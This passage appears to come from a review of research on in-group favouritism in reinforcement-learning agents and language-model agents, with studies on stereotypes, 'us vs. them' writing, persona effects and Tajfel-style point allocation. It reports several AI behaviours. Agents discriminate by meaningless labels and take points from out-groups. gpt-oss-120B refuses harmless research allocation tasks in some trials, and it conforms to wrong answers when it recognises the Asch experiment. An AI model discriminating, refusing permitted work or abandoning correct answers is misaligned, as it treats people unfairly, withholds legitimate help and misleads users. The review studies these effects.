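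Each learner trained with a community of 20 bots that had already learned either to paddle or to flail and no longer changed. Half the bots were purple and half cooperated, but the researchers varied the correlation between color and cooperation across communities, from none to perfect. They used two learning algorithms, A3C and the more advanced V-MPO, each with and without an LSTM, a network component that serves as memory. Episodes had either two or eight races. After training, they tested each learner for 50 episodes with unfamiliar bots whose color was unrelated to their behavior.

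They counted how often the learner shared a boat with purple cooperators (PC), purple defectors (PD), teal cooperators (TC) and teal defectors (TD), and combined the counts into a discrimination index:

D = |PC − TC| + |PD − TD| − |PC − PD| − |TC − TD|

The index is positive if the learner's partners differ more by color than by behavior, and negative if the reverse is true. An agent that responded only to color would score roughly 28 to 48, and one that responded only to behavior would score roughly −48 to −28. An agent that chose at random would score between −10 and 10.

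| Memory (LSTM) | Races per episode | Average index, first race | Average index, last race |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 2 | 17.8 | 21.4 |
| No | 8 | 8.7 | 13.2 |
| Yes | 2 | 17.8 | 14.1 |
| Yes | 8 | 6.8 | 4.6 |

Only agents with memory relied less on color in the last race than in the first. Agents that had trained on eight races also discriminated less before anyone had rowed, possibly because a poor first choice matters less when seven more races follow.

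Results varied widely around the averages. Agents from highly biased communities all chose more by color than by behavior, and some came close to the highest possible score. No design produced agents that reliably ignored the old link between color and behavior, even with the better algorithm, memory and eight races.

The index rose roughly in line with the bias of the training community. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues had expected a sudden jump, because an agent that maximizes reward should use color even if it is only slightly informative. They suggest that the agents hedged because each episode included only five of the 20 bots, so color could be misleading in a particular game even if it was right on average. This gradual response differs from the threshold that Yang and colleagues found, so there may be no general rule for how reliable a marker has to be before agents use it.

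In the boat race, agents from unbiased communities, where color was useless, chose partners by behavior only slightly more than by color. They had apparently not learned to pick good rowers, perhaps because it was too hard to match a four-pixel badge to a rowing style and remember both. The race therefore doesn't show that agents prefer color to a record of behavior that is equally easy to use. Even an agent that chose its partner by color could respond to behavior once in the boat. Agents usually paddled, but they flailed or stopped rowing if their partner was a defector.

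### Stereotypes that outlast the agents who formed them

The bots in the boat race never changed, so a learner's prejudice couldn't affect how they behaved. *Social coordination perpetuates stereotypic expectations and behaviors across generations* (Gelpí, Tang and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when both sides learn.

The agents gather wood or stone and sell it to a "market decider", which has its own neural network. Some agents are better at chopping wood and others at mining stone. A sale goes through only if the decider correctly guesses what the agent is selling from the agent's 16-digit identity code alone. When the codes were unrelated to skill, the decider learned each agent individually, and its predictions matched the agents' skills 95% of the time. Larger populations took longer to learn.

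Gelpí and colleagues then used three of the digits as a group label. Choppers outnumbered miners two to one in some groups, and miners outnumbered choppers two to one in the others. The rest of the code still identified each agent, so the decider could have learned everyone's skill as before. But it learned the group pattern first and began to expect wood from anyone in a mostly chopper group. A miner in that group could sell stone only when the decider guessed against the pattern, so miners increasingly gathered and sold wood, which confirmed the decider's expectation. This happened more in large populations, where learning each agent's skill takes longer but learning the group pattern does not.

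An agent's own input contained only its reward and its stock of wood and stone, so the agent could come to fit its group's stereotype without receiving its group label.

Next, the researchers replaced the agents a fifth at a time with newcomers whose skills were unrelated to their group. The newcomers also learned to sell what the decider expected, and the stereotype grew stronger with each replacement. Finally, the researchers replaced the decider with an untrained one, which learned the same stereotype from the agents' sales. By then none of the original agents remained, and the groups no longer differed in skill. The agents' total reward was significantly lower than before the replacements began.

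The new decider was correct that members of a chopper group tended to sell wood. The label predicted their behavior even though it no longer predicted their skill. The decider could not tell from its data that the agents were selling wood because earlier deciders had expected it. However, the experiment began with a real difference between the groups, so it doesn't show that a stereotype would form without one. The replacements were also gradual, so there were always experienced agents or an experienced decider to keep the convention going.

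People responded similarly to the same incentives. Gelpí and colleagues had 447 participants play either a seller or the decider, with partners whose behavior was recorded from the simulation. Sellers whose skill didn't match the market's stereotype of them less and less often offered the goods they were good at gathering. Deciders came to expect the majority's goods from everyone in a group. How strongly they did so was not meaningfully related to their scores on questionnaires about social dominance and justifying the existing system.

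### When agents need a marker

Agents can also learn to use a marker when the groups start out no different, if it helps them choose between equally good conventions. In *The emergence of segregation*, Ozaita, Baronchelli and Sánchez (2020) simulated 500 agents, each with one of two permanent markers. When two agents meet, each chooses one of two actions, much as drivers choose a side of the road. Both earn 1.5 if their actions match and 1 if they don't. Each agent learns separately how to act toward partners with its own marker and partners with the other marker.

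The outcome depended on the agents' aspiration, the payoff they treat as good enough. An agent becomes more likely to repeat an action that pays more than its aspiration and less likely to repeat one that pays less. With aspirations of 1 or lower, agents were satisfied with anything, kept whatever habits they formed and matched only about half the time. With aspirations above 1.25, they were too dissatisfied to settle on anything and did no better. With aspirations in between, they adopted shared conventions for meetings within each marker group and between the groups, and matched almost every time.

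When Ozaita and colleagues changed the game so that matching on one action earned a higher reward than matching on the other, agents whose aspirations weren't too high all chose the better action, regardless of markers. So in this model, markers organize behavior only when there are several equally good ways to coordinate. The agents couldn't see a partner's past actions, though, so they could tell partners apart only by marker.

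In *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, Smit and Santos (2024) gave agents both kinds of information. Their population has a majority of 45 agents and a minority of 5, who are otherwise identical. In each encounter, one agent, the donor, decides whether to give up some reward so that another gains more. The donor can see whether the other agent belongs to its own group and whether that agent's reputation is good or bad. The researchers fix in advance the social norm that determines how each decision changes the donor's reputation.

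Under a norm called Stern Judging, it is good to help those with a good reputation and refuse those with a bad one, and bad to do the opposite. When this norm applied to everyone and recipients gained ten times what helpers gave up, learning agents reached high levels of cooperation, and the two groups earned similar amounts. When the benefit was smaller, agents were less likely to learn to cooperate unless some of them started out cooperating.

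This fits the idea that agents rely on markers partly because conduct is hard to interpret. A reputation reduces a partner's conduct to one word, which an agent can read as quickly as a color. But reputations also need a suitable norm for judging behavior. In *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity*, also from 2024, Smit and Santos kept Stern Judging within groups but judged behavior toward outsiders by a simpler rule, under which helping is always good and refusing is always bad. Agents sometimes still learned to cooperate fairly, but often only the majority received help.

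The larger group also has more influence over the outcome. In a mathematical analysis of the same game, Smit and Santos found that if the majority never helps anyone, the minority can't sustain cooperation even among its own members, but a minority that never helps doesn't have this effect on the majority. They also found that if one group ignores group identity, discrimination is not a stable policy for the other group either.

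### From biased individuals to divided populations

In *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026) examined how a small bias in individuals can make an arbitrary label predict behavior across a population. They simulated 100 agents who discuss a set of yes-or-no issues and carry a label, A or B, unrelated to the issues. Each agent has its own opinions and a level of trust in every other agent. When one agent states an opinion, agreement increases the listener's trust in the speaker, and the listener moves toward the speaker's opinion if it trusts the speaker and away from it if it distrusts the speaker.

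Some of the agents are biased. If h measures how strongly a biased listener agrees with a statement, the listener acts as though its agreement were h + b when the speaker has the same label and h − b when the speaker has the other one. Caticha and colleagues varied the strength of the bias, b, and the fraction of agents that had it. Their simulations produced four outcomes:

- **Little or no bias.** The population still splits into two hostile camps, but the camps have nothing to do with the labels.
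- **Widespread bias toward the agent's own label.** The camps follow the labels. Agents trust those who share their label, distrust the rest and disagree with them about the issues.
- **Strong bias in only part of the population.** Trust follows the labels but opinions don't, because the unbiased agents maintain a division of opinion that cuts across them.
- **Widespread bias toward the other label.** Agents tend to distrust those who share their label and trust those who don't, but they never form consistent camps.

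The researchers built the bias into the agents rather than having them learn it from rewards, and without it the population ignored the labels. The word "emergent" in the title applies to the connection between label and opinion. Once the camps follow the labels, an unbiased newcomer could correctly predict most agents' opinions from their letters. The same individual bias can also produce different kinds of division depending on how many agents share it, so you can't tell whether the label will come to matter by testing one agent alone.

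## Do language models write as if they belonged to a side?

Most language models write more warmly about "us" than about "them", to roughly the same degree as the human text they learned from. Unlike Köster and colleagues' agents, a language model has learned from text by people who belonged to families, companies and political parties, so it can sound loyal without belonging to a group.

### Finishing "We are" and "They are"

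In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 language models write sentences beginning with "We are" or "They are". Some were base models, trained only to predict the next piece of text. Others were trained further to follow instructions or to give answers that people prefer. After discarding very short or repetitive sentences, the researchers had about 1,000 of each kind from each model. A separate program then classified each sentence as positive, neutral or negative.

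Hu and colleagues compared sentences beginning "We are" and "They are" using odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. In the 56 models that could simply continue these openings, the odds of a positive sentence were 1.93 times as high after "We are" as after "They are", and the odds of a negative sentence were 2.15 times as high after "They are" as after "We are". All but four of these models showed a significant bias in praise, and all but six showed one in hostility.

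The paper overstates the first result when it describes "We are" sentences as 93% more likely to be positive. The odds ratio was 1.93, so if 30% of a model's "They are" sentences were positive, about 45% of its "We are" sentences would be, making them about 50% more likely to be positive.

To find out how people write, the researchers ran the same analysis on four large web text collections of the kind developers use to train models. The table gives the main results as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference.

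| Who wrote the sentences | Praise: positive after "We are" | Hostility: negative after "They are" |
|---|---|---|
| 56 models continuing the bare phrase | 1.93 | 2.15 |
| People, in web text | 1.68 | 1.70 |
| Chatbots, in real conversations | 1.80 | 1.57 |
| Users, in the same conversations | 1.86 | 2.58 |
| Three model families before training on partisan tweets | 1.86 | 1.83 |
| The same families afterward | 4.61 | 6.50 |

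When each of the 56 models was compared separately with the human average, 44 showed no significant difference in praise and 42 showed none in hostility. This doesn't prove that those models matched the average, since a test can miss a real difference, and the models' combined figures are somewhat higher than those for people.

Much of the praise may be ordinary self-presentation. When Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to finish "we are" in an earlier version of the study, it repeatedly wrote lines such as "We are ready to tackle any challenge that comes our way." A company might put that on its website without thinking about outsiders. "We" and "they" sentences also tended to be about different topics. But after the researchers controlled for topic, 44 of 51 models still showed the bias in praise and 37 still showed the bias in hostility.

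In another check, the researchers kept the group the same and changed only the pronoun. They had GPT-2, a small model, continue phrases such as "As women, we are" and "As women, they are", and found about the same bias as before. The model had apparently learned how people write about a group they belong to, whichever group it is.

In *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns and Social Groups*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) also found both biases in all ten Chinese models they tested. Written Chinese has a separate "they" for groups of women, and the base models were more negative after that pronoun than after the default one. So what a model writes after "they" reflects what people tend to write about those the pronoun refers to, not only their status as an out-group.

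### Chatbots and their users

Models with further training generally showed less bias than base models, with odds ratios mostly below 2. However, many of them didn't continue a bare "We are", so Hu and colleagues gave them a random sentence from the web as context and asked for a new sentence that began with the required words. This change of prompt can itself affect the measured bias. Among the few models that could handle both prompts, one showed less of both biases with the longer prompt and another showed more.

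Comparing related models gives a better idea of what the training does. In three pairs of model families, the versions trained to follow instructions were less hostile to "them" but no less positive about "us". Training on human preferences seemed to reduce both biases, but the models in that comparison had received different prompts. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) report that, in Chinese, training on instructions often narrowed the gap in sentiment, while a gap in toxic language was more persistent.

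Some newer models show the same biases. In *Us-vs-Them bias in Large Language Models*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025) tested five models, including GPT-4.1 and Grok 3. All five wrote positively about "us", and all but DeepSeek-3.1 wrote with hostility about "them". GPT-4.1 scored the sentences, including its own, and gave its own the highest in-group score, so the ranking of the models is less reliable than the general pattern.

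Hu and colleagues also found about 25,000 sentences with the two openings in real conversations with chatbots. The chatbots showed both biases, but their users were considerably more hostile to "them". These figures are hard to interpret because a chatbot writes what people ask for. If a user wants an "About us" page for a bakery, the cheerful "We are" sentences reveal little about the model. But in Liu and colleagues' sample of Chinese conversations, the chatbots' replies showed a strong preference for "us" while users showed no significant one, so the chatbots weren't simply copying their users' tone.

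### Adding and removing biased text

Hu and colleagues further trained three families of models on tweets by US Republicans and Democrats to test whether training text causes the bias. Both biases rose sharply, and hostility rose more, from an odds ratio of 1.83 to 6.50.

They then repeated the training with a small version of GPT-2, removing some or all of the tweets' positive sentences about "us", negative sentences about "them", or both. Removing half made only a small difference, and removing all of one kind reduced the bias further. Removing all of both kinds lowered the biases to about the level of the original GPT-2 or below, and the preference for "us" almost disappeared.

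This is good evidence that a model's bias depends on its training text. It is less direct evidence of where the bias originally came from, because training a model from scratch on unbiased text would have cost too much. Still, ordinary web text has the same imbalance, and a model that learns to predict such text should reproduce it, even without any feeling of belonging to a group. *Large language models act as if they are part of a group*, a commentary on the study, gives much the same explanation.

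The filter also removed almost exactly the kind of sentence the test counts. The experiment therefore shows that a model reproduces the mix of sentences it was trained on, but it doesn't show that filtering would change how the model treats anyone.

Removing the bias from a finished model may be harder. In *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) searched four older models for the internal connections that contributed most to it. Disrupting the top 1% of these connections lowered the bias score by 3% to 36%, compared with 2% to 10% for random connections. However, disrupting the top connections also damaged the models' general language ability.

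This score may not measure the right thing. It is based on the next word, which, according to the published figures, was slightly more positive after out-group prompts than after in-group prompts in all four models. The expected difference appeared only when the models wrote longer continuations.

### Giving the model an identity

Researchers can also assign the model to a side. In *Persona Setting Pitfall*, Dong, Chin and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to rate its agreement with six typically Republican and six typically Democratic statements from −3 to +3. They then told it that it was a Republican or a Democrat and asked again.

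| Assigned identity | Agreement with Republican statements | Agreement with Democratic statements |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.53 | +2.43 |
| Republican | +0.90 | −0.54 |
| Democrat | −2.54 | +2.84 |

Dong and colleagues conclude that bias against the out-group was at least as strong as bias toward the in-group. When given a Republican identity, for example, GPT-4o moved 2.97 points away from the Democratic statements and 2.43 points toward the Republican ones. But it had more room to move in the first direction. As a share of the available room, the two shifts were nearly equal, at 55% and 54% for the Republican identity and 69% and 72% for the Democratic one.

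The larger problem is that the prompt assigned the model political views as well as a party. The Republican version described the model as believing that the government "should provide fewer services and leave things up to the free market". Disagreeing with Democratic statements is then part of playing the role, which is different from treating Democrats badly. When the researchers used only the party's name or only the description of its views, the shifts were in the same direction but much smaller.

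The results depend heavily on how the identity is worded. In *I Am Not Them* (2024), an earlier paper from the same group, one version of the Republican identity barely changed agreement with conservative values and slightly raised agreement with liberal ones, while a version based on a dictionary definition clearly shifted responses toward conservative values.

Dong and colleagues' gender test comes closer to using a bare label, since the prompt said only "Suppose you are a man" or "Suppose you are a woman". Prompted as a man, GPT-4o objected more strongly to hostile statements about men and less strongly to those about women. Prompted as a woman, it objected less strongly to hostile statements about men, but also slightly less strongly to those about women, which isn't in-group favoritism. "Man" and "woman" are also not meaningless labels.

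### A similar peer or a correct one?

In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an assigned identity affects whom a model believes. They gave a model a one-sentence persona and a multiple-choice question. After it answered, they showed it the answers of two peers, one with a similar persona and one with a different one, and asked for a final answer. The table shows how often GPT-4o's final answer was correct on MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult questions from many subjects.

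| Which peer was right | Personas only slightly different in similarity | Personas as different as possible in similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60.5% | 52.8% |
| The less similar peer | 71.9% | 58.0% |
| The more similar peer | 72.9% | 87.0% |

When the two peers were about equally similar to the model's persona, a correct answer from either one helped by about 12 percentage points. When one peer was almost identical to the persona and the other was unrelated, a correct answer helped by 34 points if it came from the similar peer and by only 5 if it came from the unrelated one. The other two models in the study, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B, also did better when the similar peer was right.

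The effect was weaker when the model saw only one peer, who was always wrong. GPT-4o adopted a similar peer's wrong answer 38.3% of the time and a dissimilar peer's 30.8% of the time. For Qwen3-8B, the rates were 75.5% and 72.6%, so receiving a suggestion mattered much more than whether the peer was similar.

The model may also have taken similarity as a sign of expertise. In the paper's sample prompt, the model plays a software engineer who values logic. The similar peer is a data scientist known for analytical thinking, and the dissimilar peer is an artist who prefers intuition to technical analysis. On a technical question, trusting the data scientist could be a sensible guess about who knows more. Lei and colleagues used a varied set of personas, which may have partly evened this out. A more direct test would show the same two peers to a model playing an artist. If it still trusted the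 data scientist, the cause would be expertise rather than similarity.

Their other checks don't show whether the bias comes from group loyalty or from reliance on peers who seem qualified. The bias nearly vanished when they hid the peers' personas, but this would happen in either case, because the model could no longer tell the peers apart. GPT-4o was also more biased in subjects where it was less accurate. That could also fit both explanations, since people who are unsure of an answer may favor their own group or rely more on whoever seems qualified. An instruction to judge answers only on their correctness reduced the bias more than two elaborate reasoning procedures did.

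### From a sentence to a decision

None of these experiments involves a minimal group. "They are" doesn't name a group, while "Republican" and "data scientist" carry a lot of information about a person. The results also look different from those of minimal group experiments, in which people seem readier to help their own side than to harm the other. The models' continuations of the bare phrases showed hostility about as clearly as praise, which is easier to explain if the models learned from people writing about opponents they had real quarrels with.

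A model also gives up nothing, and gives nobody anything, by writing a sentence. It might praise "us" because companies do, and still divide money evenly between two recipients. Neutral writing wouldn't guarantee fair decisions either. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* that models making real decisions can develop new biases as they try out different options. A test for favoritism in Tajfel's sense needs an invented label and something for the model to hand out.

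## Do language-model agents favor arbitrarily labeled peers?

Many language models favor peers who share a meaningless label with them, at least when they give up nothing by doing so, but some of the newest models treat peers alike regardless of label. In these experiments, the language models act as agents. A program describes a situation, the model picks an action, and the program works out the consequences and prompts the model again.

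### Kappa and Tilon

*Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents* (Lee, 2026) tested how a label affects agents over many encounters. It simulated a society of 20 agents, half labeled Kappa and half Tilon. All 20 ran on the same model, but each had its own short personality description, such as "diplomatic and fair". On each turn, the program picked an agent and a partner at random. The agent could compliment its partner, cooperate with it, offer it an alliance, stay neutral, criticize it or gossip to it about someone else.

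The program also scored each agent's trust in every other agent from 0 to 1, starting at 0.5. A compliment raised the two agents' trust in each other by 0.15, cooperation raised it by 0.20, criticism lowered it by 0.15, and a neutral response had no effect. Each agent's prompt listed its current scores, so the scores could influence what it did next.

Lee tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They have 7 to 12 billion parameters, so they are small compared with today's leading systems. Each model completed 20 runs of 500 turns in each condition. The table gives the final trust gap, which is the agents' average trust in their own group minus their average trust in the other group.

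| Model | Labels hidden | Labels visible throughout | Two labels per turn | Cooperation limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (8B) | −0.003 | 0.100 | 0.070 | 0.062 |
| Falcon 3 (10B) | −0.002 | 0.046 | 0.022 | 0.043 |
| Mistral NeMo (12B) | −0.003 | 0.038 | 0.029 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | −0.002 | 0.033 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | −0.006 | 0.033 | 0.025 | 0.031 |
| OLMo 2 (7B) | −0.005 | 0.014 | 0.004 | 0.000 |

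Every model trusted its own group more when the labels were visible, by 0.014 to 0.100, but there was practically no gap when they were hidden. The gaps were small even with visible labels. A single compliment is worth 0.15, so the largest gap, Qwen3's, equals about two-thirds of a compliment per partner. OLMo's gap was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs and is clear only in the average of all 20 runs.

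In the "visible throughout" condition, each prompt contained 21 group labels, because the list of trust scores showed each of the 19 other agents' groups. Lee then removed the labels from the list, leaving only the agent's own and its partner's. Between 34% and 80% of the bias remained, depending on the model, measured from the hidden-label baseline. Half of OLMo's bias remained, but this was a gap of only 0.004.

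The last column shows a test of whether scarcity makes agents favor their group more. Agents could cooperate or offer an alliance only twice in every ten of their own turns. The gap was smaller in all six models. The rules may have caused part of this drop, since the program turned any further cooperation into a neutral response, which left agents with fewer ways to favor anyone. The groups also weren't competing for anything, because an agent that used up its allowance on its own group took nothing from the other.

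### What 500 turns add up to

Lee attributes the trust gap to small preferences that compound over a long simulation. But only one agent acts on each turn, so each agent acts about 25 times in 500 turns, and any two agents meet only two or three times.

This makes it possible to check whether the bias compounded. Lee calculated how much more an average encounter raised an agent's trust in its partner when the partner belonged to its own group. For Qwen3 the difference was 0.054. Each pair met about 2.6 times, so simple addition would produce a gap of about 0.14, more than the 0.100 Lee observed. The same calculation also overestimates the gap for the other five models, probably in part because trust scores can't rise above 1.

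A steady preference, repeated a few times, is therefore enough to explain the gap. Lee found that the gap was still growing at turn 500, but a steady preference would also produce that growth. The average could hide a preference that strengthened during the run, though.

### A bias in who receives each action

Suppose an agent has 50 encounters with each group and gives 60 compliments in total. If it is fair, each group receives about 30. If it favors its own group, the split might be 40 and 20. An auditor who counts only the total will find 60 in both cases.

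Llama's agents behaved much like this. When the labels became visible, the share of each type of action changed by at most 0.6 percentage points, yet these agents complimented members of their own group 11.9 percentage points more often than members of the other. In four of the models the mix of actions changed more, but signs of hostility, measured as criticism and gossip, did not increase in any of them.

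The breakdown for Qwen3 in the limited-cooperation condition shows where the bias was.

| Qwen3's action | Toward its own group | Toward the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Compliment | 39.6% | 30.1% |
| Cooperate | 21.6% | 14.6% |
| Stay neutral | 38.8% | 55.1% |
| Criticize | 0.0% | 0.1% |

These percentages also explain the trust measure. The extra compliments are worth about 0.095 × 0.15 and the extra cooperation 0.07 × 0.20, which add up to 0.028, the published difference in trust per encounter for this condition. (Lee's overall ranges for the differences in percentage points don't agree. The abstract gives 5 to 16 and the main text 6 to 30, so figures for a particular action are a safer guide.)

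The bias isn't hard to find if an auditor knows which grouping to check. Each agent names the target of its action, so the auditor could sort the log by the target's group and compare the actions toward each group. Choosing the grouping is harder, because agents in a working system might respond to a partner's employer, model family or job title, and an auditor would have to check each of these separately.

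Agents showed their bias by withholding friendly acts from outsiders. Falcon's average trust was about 0.67 when labels were hidden. When labels were visible, trust stayed at 0.67 within groups but fell to 0.62 between them. The models almost never criticized anyone, whatever the label, so these results are not good evidence on whether agents, like people, are more reluctant to harm outsiders than to withhold rewards from them.

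### Rivals that nobody mentioned

Lee interprets the difference between hidden and visible labels as a sign that models, like people, discriminate when a group is prominent in the situation. The comparison can't establish this, because the prompt in the hidden condition gave the agent's own label but not its partner's, and an agent that doesn't know its partner's group can't favor its own, however biased it is. The near-zero gap in the hidden condition confirms that the simulation's rules don't create favoritism by themselves. Better evidence about prominence is that 21 labels per turn produced a larger gap than two did, with a statistically significant difference in five of the six models.

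In a repeat of the experiment, Lee recorded the one-sentence reason that agents gave for each action. Between 7% and 31% of these reasons mentioned Kappa or Tilon, depending on the model, and most mentioned no group. One Qwen3 agent wrote that it was staying neutral "since we are from rival groups", although nothing in the prompt described the groups as rivals. A label that is meaningless to the experimenter can still suggest a conflict to a model trained on many stories about two opposing groups. However, the stated reasons may not be what determined the actions.

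Like human participants, the models may have taken a line such as "Target's group: Tilon" as a hint about what the experimenter wanted. To test this, Lee told agents outright that the groups were competing and that sticking together could be beneficial. If the models were only following hints, this stronger hint should have increased the bias, but the trust gap shrank in four of the six models.

This evidence is inconclusive. In three of those four, agents complimented almost everyone under the new prompt (98% to 99% of turns), which left hardly any room for favoritism. Qwen3's agents instead gossiped, which they had almost never done under the neutral prompt, and they did so more often to members of the other group.

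### A single division of points

Lee's second study, *Toward a Social Psychology of AI* (2026), is closer to Tajfel's design. As Chen describes it, agents sorted into arbitrary groups each made a single allocation to peers they had never met, and gave up nothing by doing so. They favored their own group, and Chen's comparison with newer results implies that members of a minority did so more strongly. Because each agent made only one decision, the bias can't come from accumulated trust or returned compliments.

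Chen repeated this kind of test with 18 models. Each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of another, without any record of past behavior. Chen's score was the in-group member's lead in points when labels were visible minus its lead when they were hidden. A score of 6 corresponds to a split of about 8–2, and 10 means the in-group member got everything.

| Model | Lead the label gave the in-group (points out of 10) |
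|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-terra | 9.57 |
| gpt-5.4 | 9.24 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 6.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 2.72 |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 1.55 |
| gpt-6-astra | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 |

Some of these models favored their own group more strongly than any group of people in the classic experiments did, while three current ones divided the points evenly. Chen, Leng and Yuan found in 2024 that this favoritism grows with a model's capacity, but that pattern doesn't hold for the newest models. Something other than general ability must account for the difference between gpt-5.4 and gpt-6-astra, perhaps the way developers train models to treat others.

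The exact numbers also depend on the prompt. Chen tried four wordings, and the effect of the label varied by three to five points between them. Using the word "team" instead of "group" was enough to push gpt-5.4 and gpt-5.6-terra to the maximum. A figure such as 6.23 therefore describes a model together with one particular prompt. (Whether the effect survives when agents can keep the points for themselves is a question for the next section.)

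A model that ignores "Blue" and "Gold" might still respond to a meaningful label. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested whether five models act with consideration for other models' welfare. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more consideration for their own model family than for others. Experiments with deliberately false labels in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* indicate that the family name in the prompt is what affects cooperation. But a family name is not arbitrary, because models from the same family share a developer and often behave similarly, so an agent could have practical reasons to treat them differently.

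### Payoff matrices for 64 agents

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, gave agents payoff matrices much like those Tajfel gave schoolboys. They created 64 gpt-4o-mini agents, each playing a student at the same school, and randomly divided them into two groups. In each trial, an agent chose one of 13 columns, which set the points for two other students. Column 7 gave both the same amount, and lower-numbered columns increasingly favored the in-group member.

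The researchers used three kinds of matrix, which differed in how much the out-group member lost for each point the in-group member gained. For comparison, agents also allocated points to two members of the same group. The table gives the average column the agents chose.

| Out-group loss per in-group point | Both recipients from one group | One from each group | One from each group, out-group said to be human |
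|---|---|---|---|
| About 2 points | 6.7–6.8 | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| 1 point | 6.8–6.9 | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| About half a point | 6.5–6.8 | 2.84 | 6.95 |

The agents treated two members of the same group almost equally, but favored their own group when the recipients came from different groups. A simple preference for low column numbers can't explain this difference, because it would also have appeared in the same-group trials. When the researchers swapped the rows of one matrix, the agents' choices moved to the other end of it, as expected if they favored their own group.

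In the one-for-one matrix, the average choice gave the in-group member about 62% of the points, close to the 57% to 61% in the Bristol boys' simplest matrix. Chen's result for gpt-4o-mini corresponds to about 64%, if the model split the points evenly without labels. The two tasks are very different, so their similar results are some evidence that the bias isn't specific to either one. However, all of Wang and colleagues' agents were copies of gpt-4o-mini, so 64 agents provide far less independent evidence than 64 people would.

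Two of the matrices included negative numbers, and agents sometimes took points from the out-group. One agent gave its "classmate" 19 points and the out-group student −14, explaining that it wanted to support its own group. It had chosen column 7 whenever both recipients came from the same group. Like Tajfel's matrices, these don't distinguish a wish to help the in-group from a wish to harm the out-group. But agents moved less far from the middle when each in-group point took more points from the out-group, which suggests they gave some weight to the harm.

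The groups were also not strictly minimal. The prompt told each agent that its own outcome depended on how others allocated points, so an agent might favor its group because it expected the group to favor it in return, as Yamagishi proposes people do. Agents also wrote notes after each trial that they could use in later ones. Their favoritism increased from the early trials to the late ones, so the final averages reflect both the label and the agents' memory of what they had already done.

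### When the other group is human

In the last column of the table, all 64 agents belonged to one group and the prompt said that everyone in the other group was human. The favoritism disappeared in all three matrices. Wang and colleagues suggest that models have learned a norm of treating people fairly, which suppresses the bias they otherwise show.

This is plausible, given how much effort developers put into making models considerate toward people. But the new prompt also replaced an arbitrary label with an informative one, and any informative description might have weakened the bias. The prompt was also odd because it told a model playing a schoolchild that the other children were human, as though its own character were not. A useful control would describe the other group as robots or as pupils from another school. If favoritism returned for the robots but not for the pupils, the case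 for a norm toward humans would be much stronger.

Favoritism also returned when agents doubted that the other group was really human. It was sometimes slight and sometimes as strong as it was among agents. An agent's fairness toward people is therefore fragile if it depends on believing that they are human, because others can tamper with that belief.

### Refusing to take part

People in Tajfel's experiments nearly always filled in the booklet, but a language model may refuse because dividing rewards by group membership resembles the discrimination its developers trained it to avoid. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) asked gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to allocate points between members of two groups. Some prompts named the psychological experiment, and others presented an ordinary task. The table shows how often the model refused, with 160 trials in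 each cell.

| Groups | Experiment not named | Experiment named |
|---|---|---|
| Klee and Kandinsky | 14.4% | 23.8% |
| Nonsense names, assigned by coin toss | 19.4% | 10.0% |

Naming the experiment seemed to increase refusals for the painters' groups and reduce them for the invented ones. Bose suggests that with invented groups, the name made it clearer that the task was a harmless exercise. Each change in the refusal rate was only about nine points, and each rate has a margin of error of up to seven points, so the reversal may not be reliable.

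The effect of personality was much clearer. The model refused far less often, in under 5% of trials, when the prompt began with one sentence describing a personality. It made little difference whether that personality was warm and cooperative or skeptical and independent. The agents used by Lee and by Wang and colleagues all had personalities, which may have kept refusals down, so results from studies with and without personalities may not be comparable.

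Refusals can distort a measurement of favoritism in either direction. Suppose a model would split ten points evenly in 60 of 100 trials and give its own group eight points in the other 40. The in-group's true average is 6.2 points. If the model refuses 24 times, the remaining answers average 5.6 if it refuses only when it would have favored its group, and 6.6 if it refuses only when it would have split evenly. A researcher who has only the 76 answers can't tell which has happened. Comparing two prompts is even riskier if their refusal rates differ, because the averages could change even if the model's bias doesn't.

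When Bose's model answered prompts that named the experiment rather than refusing, it favored the in-group modestly. With no personality or the cooperative one, it gave the in-group about 61% or 62% of the points for the painters' groups and 57% for the invented ones. Bose treats the refusals as the main finding because no one can know what the missing answers would have been.

Bose almost missed the refusals because the analysis software searched for phrases with straight apostrophes, but the model used curly ones. The software therefore recorded the refusals as unreadable answers. Researchers who routinely discard unreadable answers could easily make the same mistake without noticing.

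### Recognizing a famous experiment

The minimal group paradigm appears in many textbooks, and probably in the training text of every large language model. A model might therefore favor its group because the prompt resembles the experiment and the model reproduces the published result. This problem is called contamination. It is worse than the usual worry that participants will guess the hypothesis, as Tajfel's schoolboys might have, because the model has probably been trained on results that the boys could not have read.

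Bose also tested models on Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which people judged which of three lines matched a fourth after everyone else in the room had deliberately given the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the group about a third of the time. When the prompt presented the task as routine, gpt-oss-120B never conformed. When the prompt called it a replication of Asch's experiment, the model conformed in 83.3% of the trials where the others gave a wrong answer, sometimes stating the correct answer before overriding it. With strings of symbols in place of lines, the rate was 39.2%. Two Llama models hardly ever conformed in either case.

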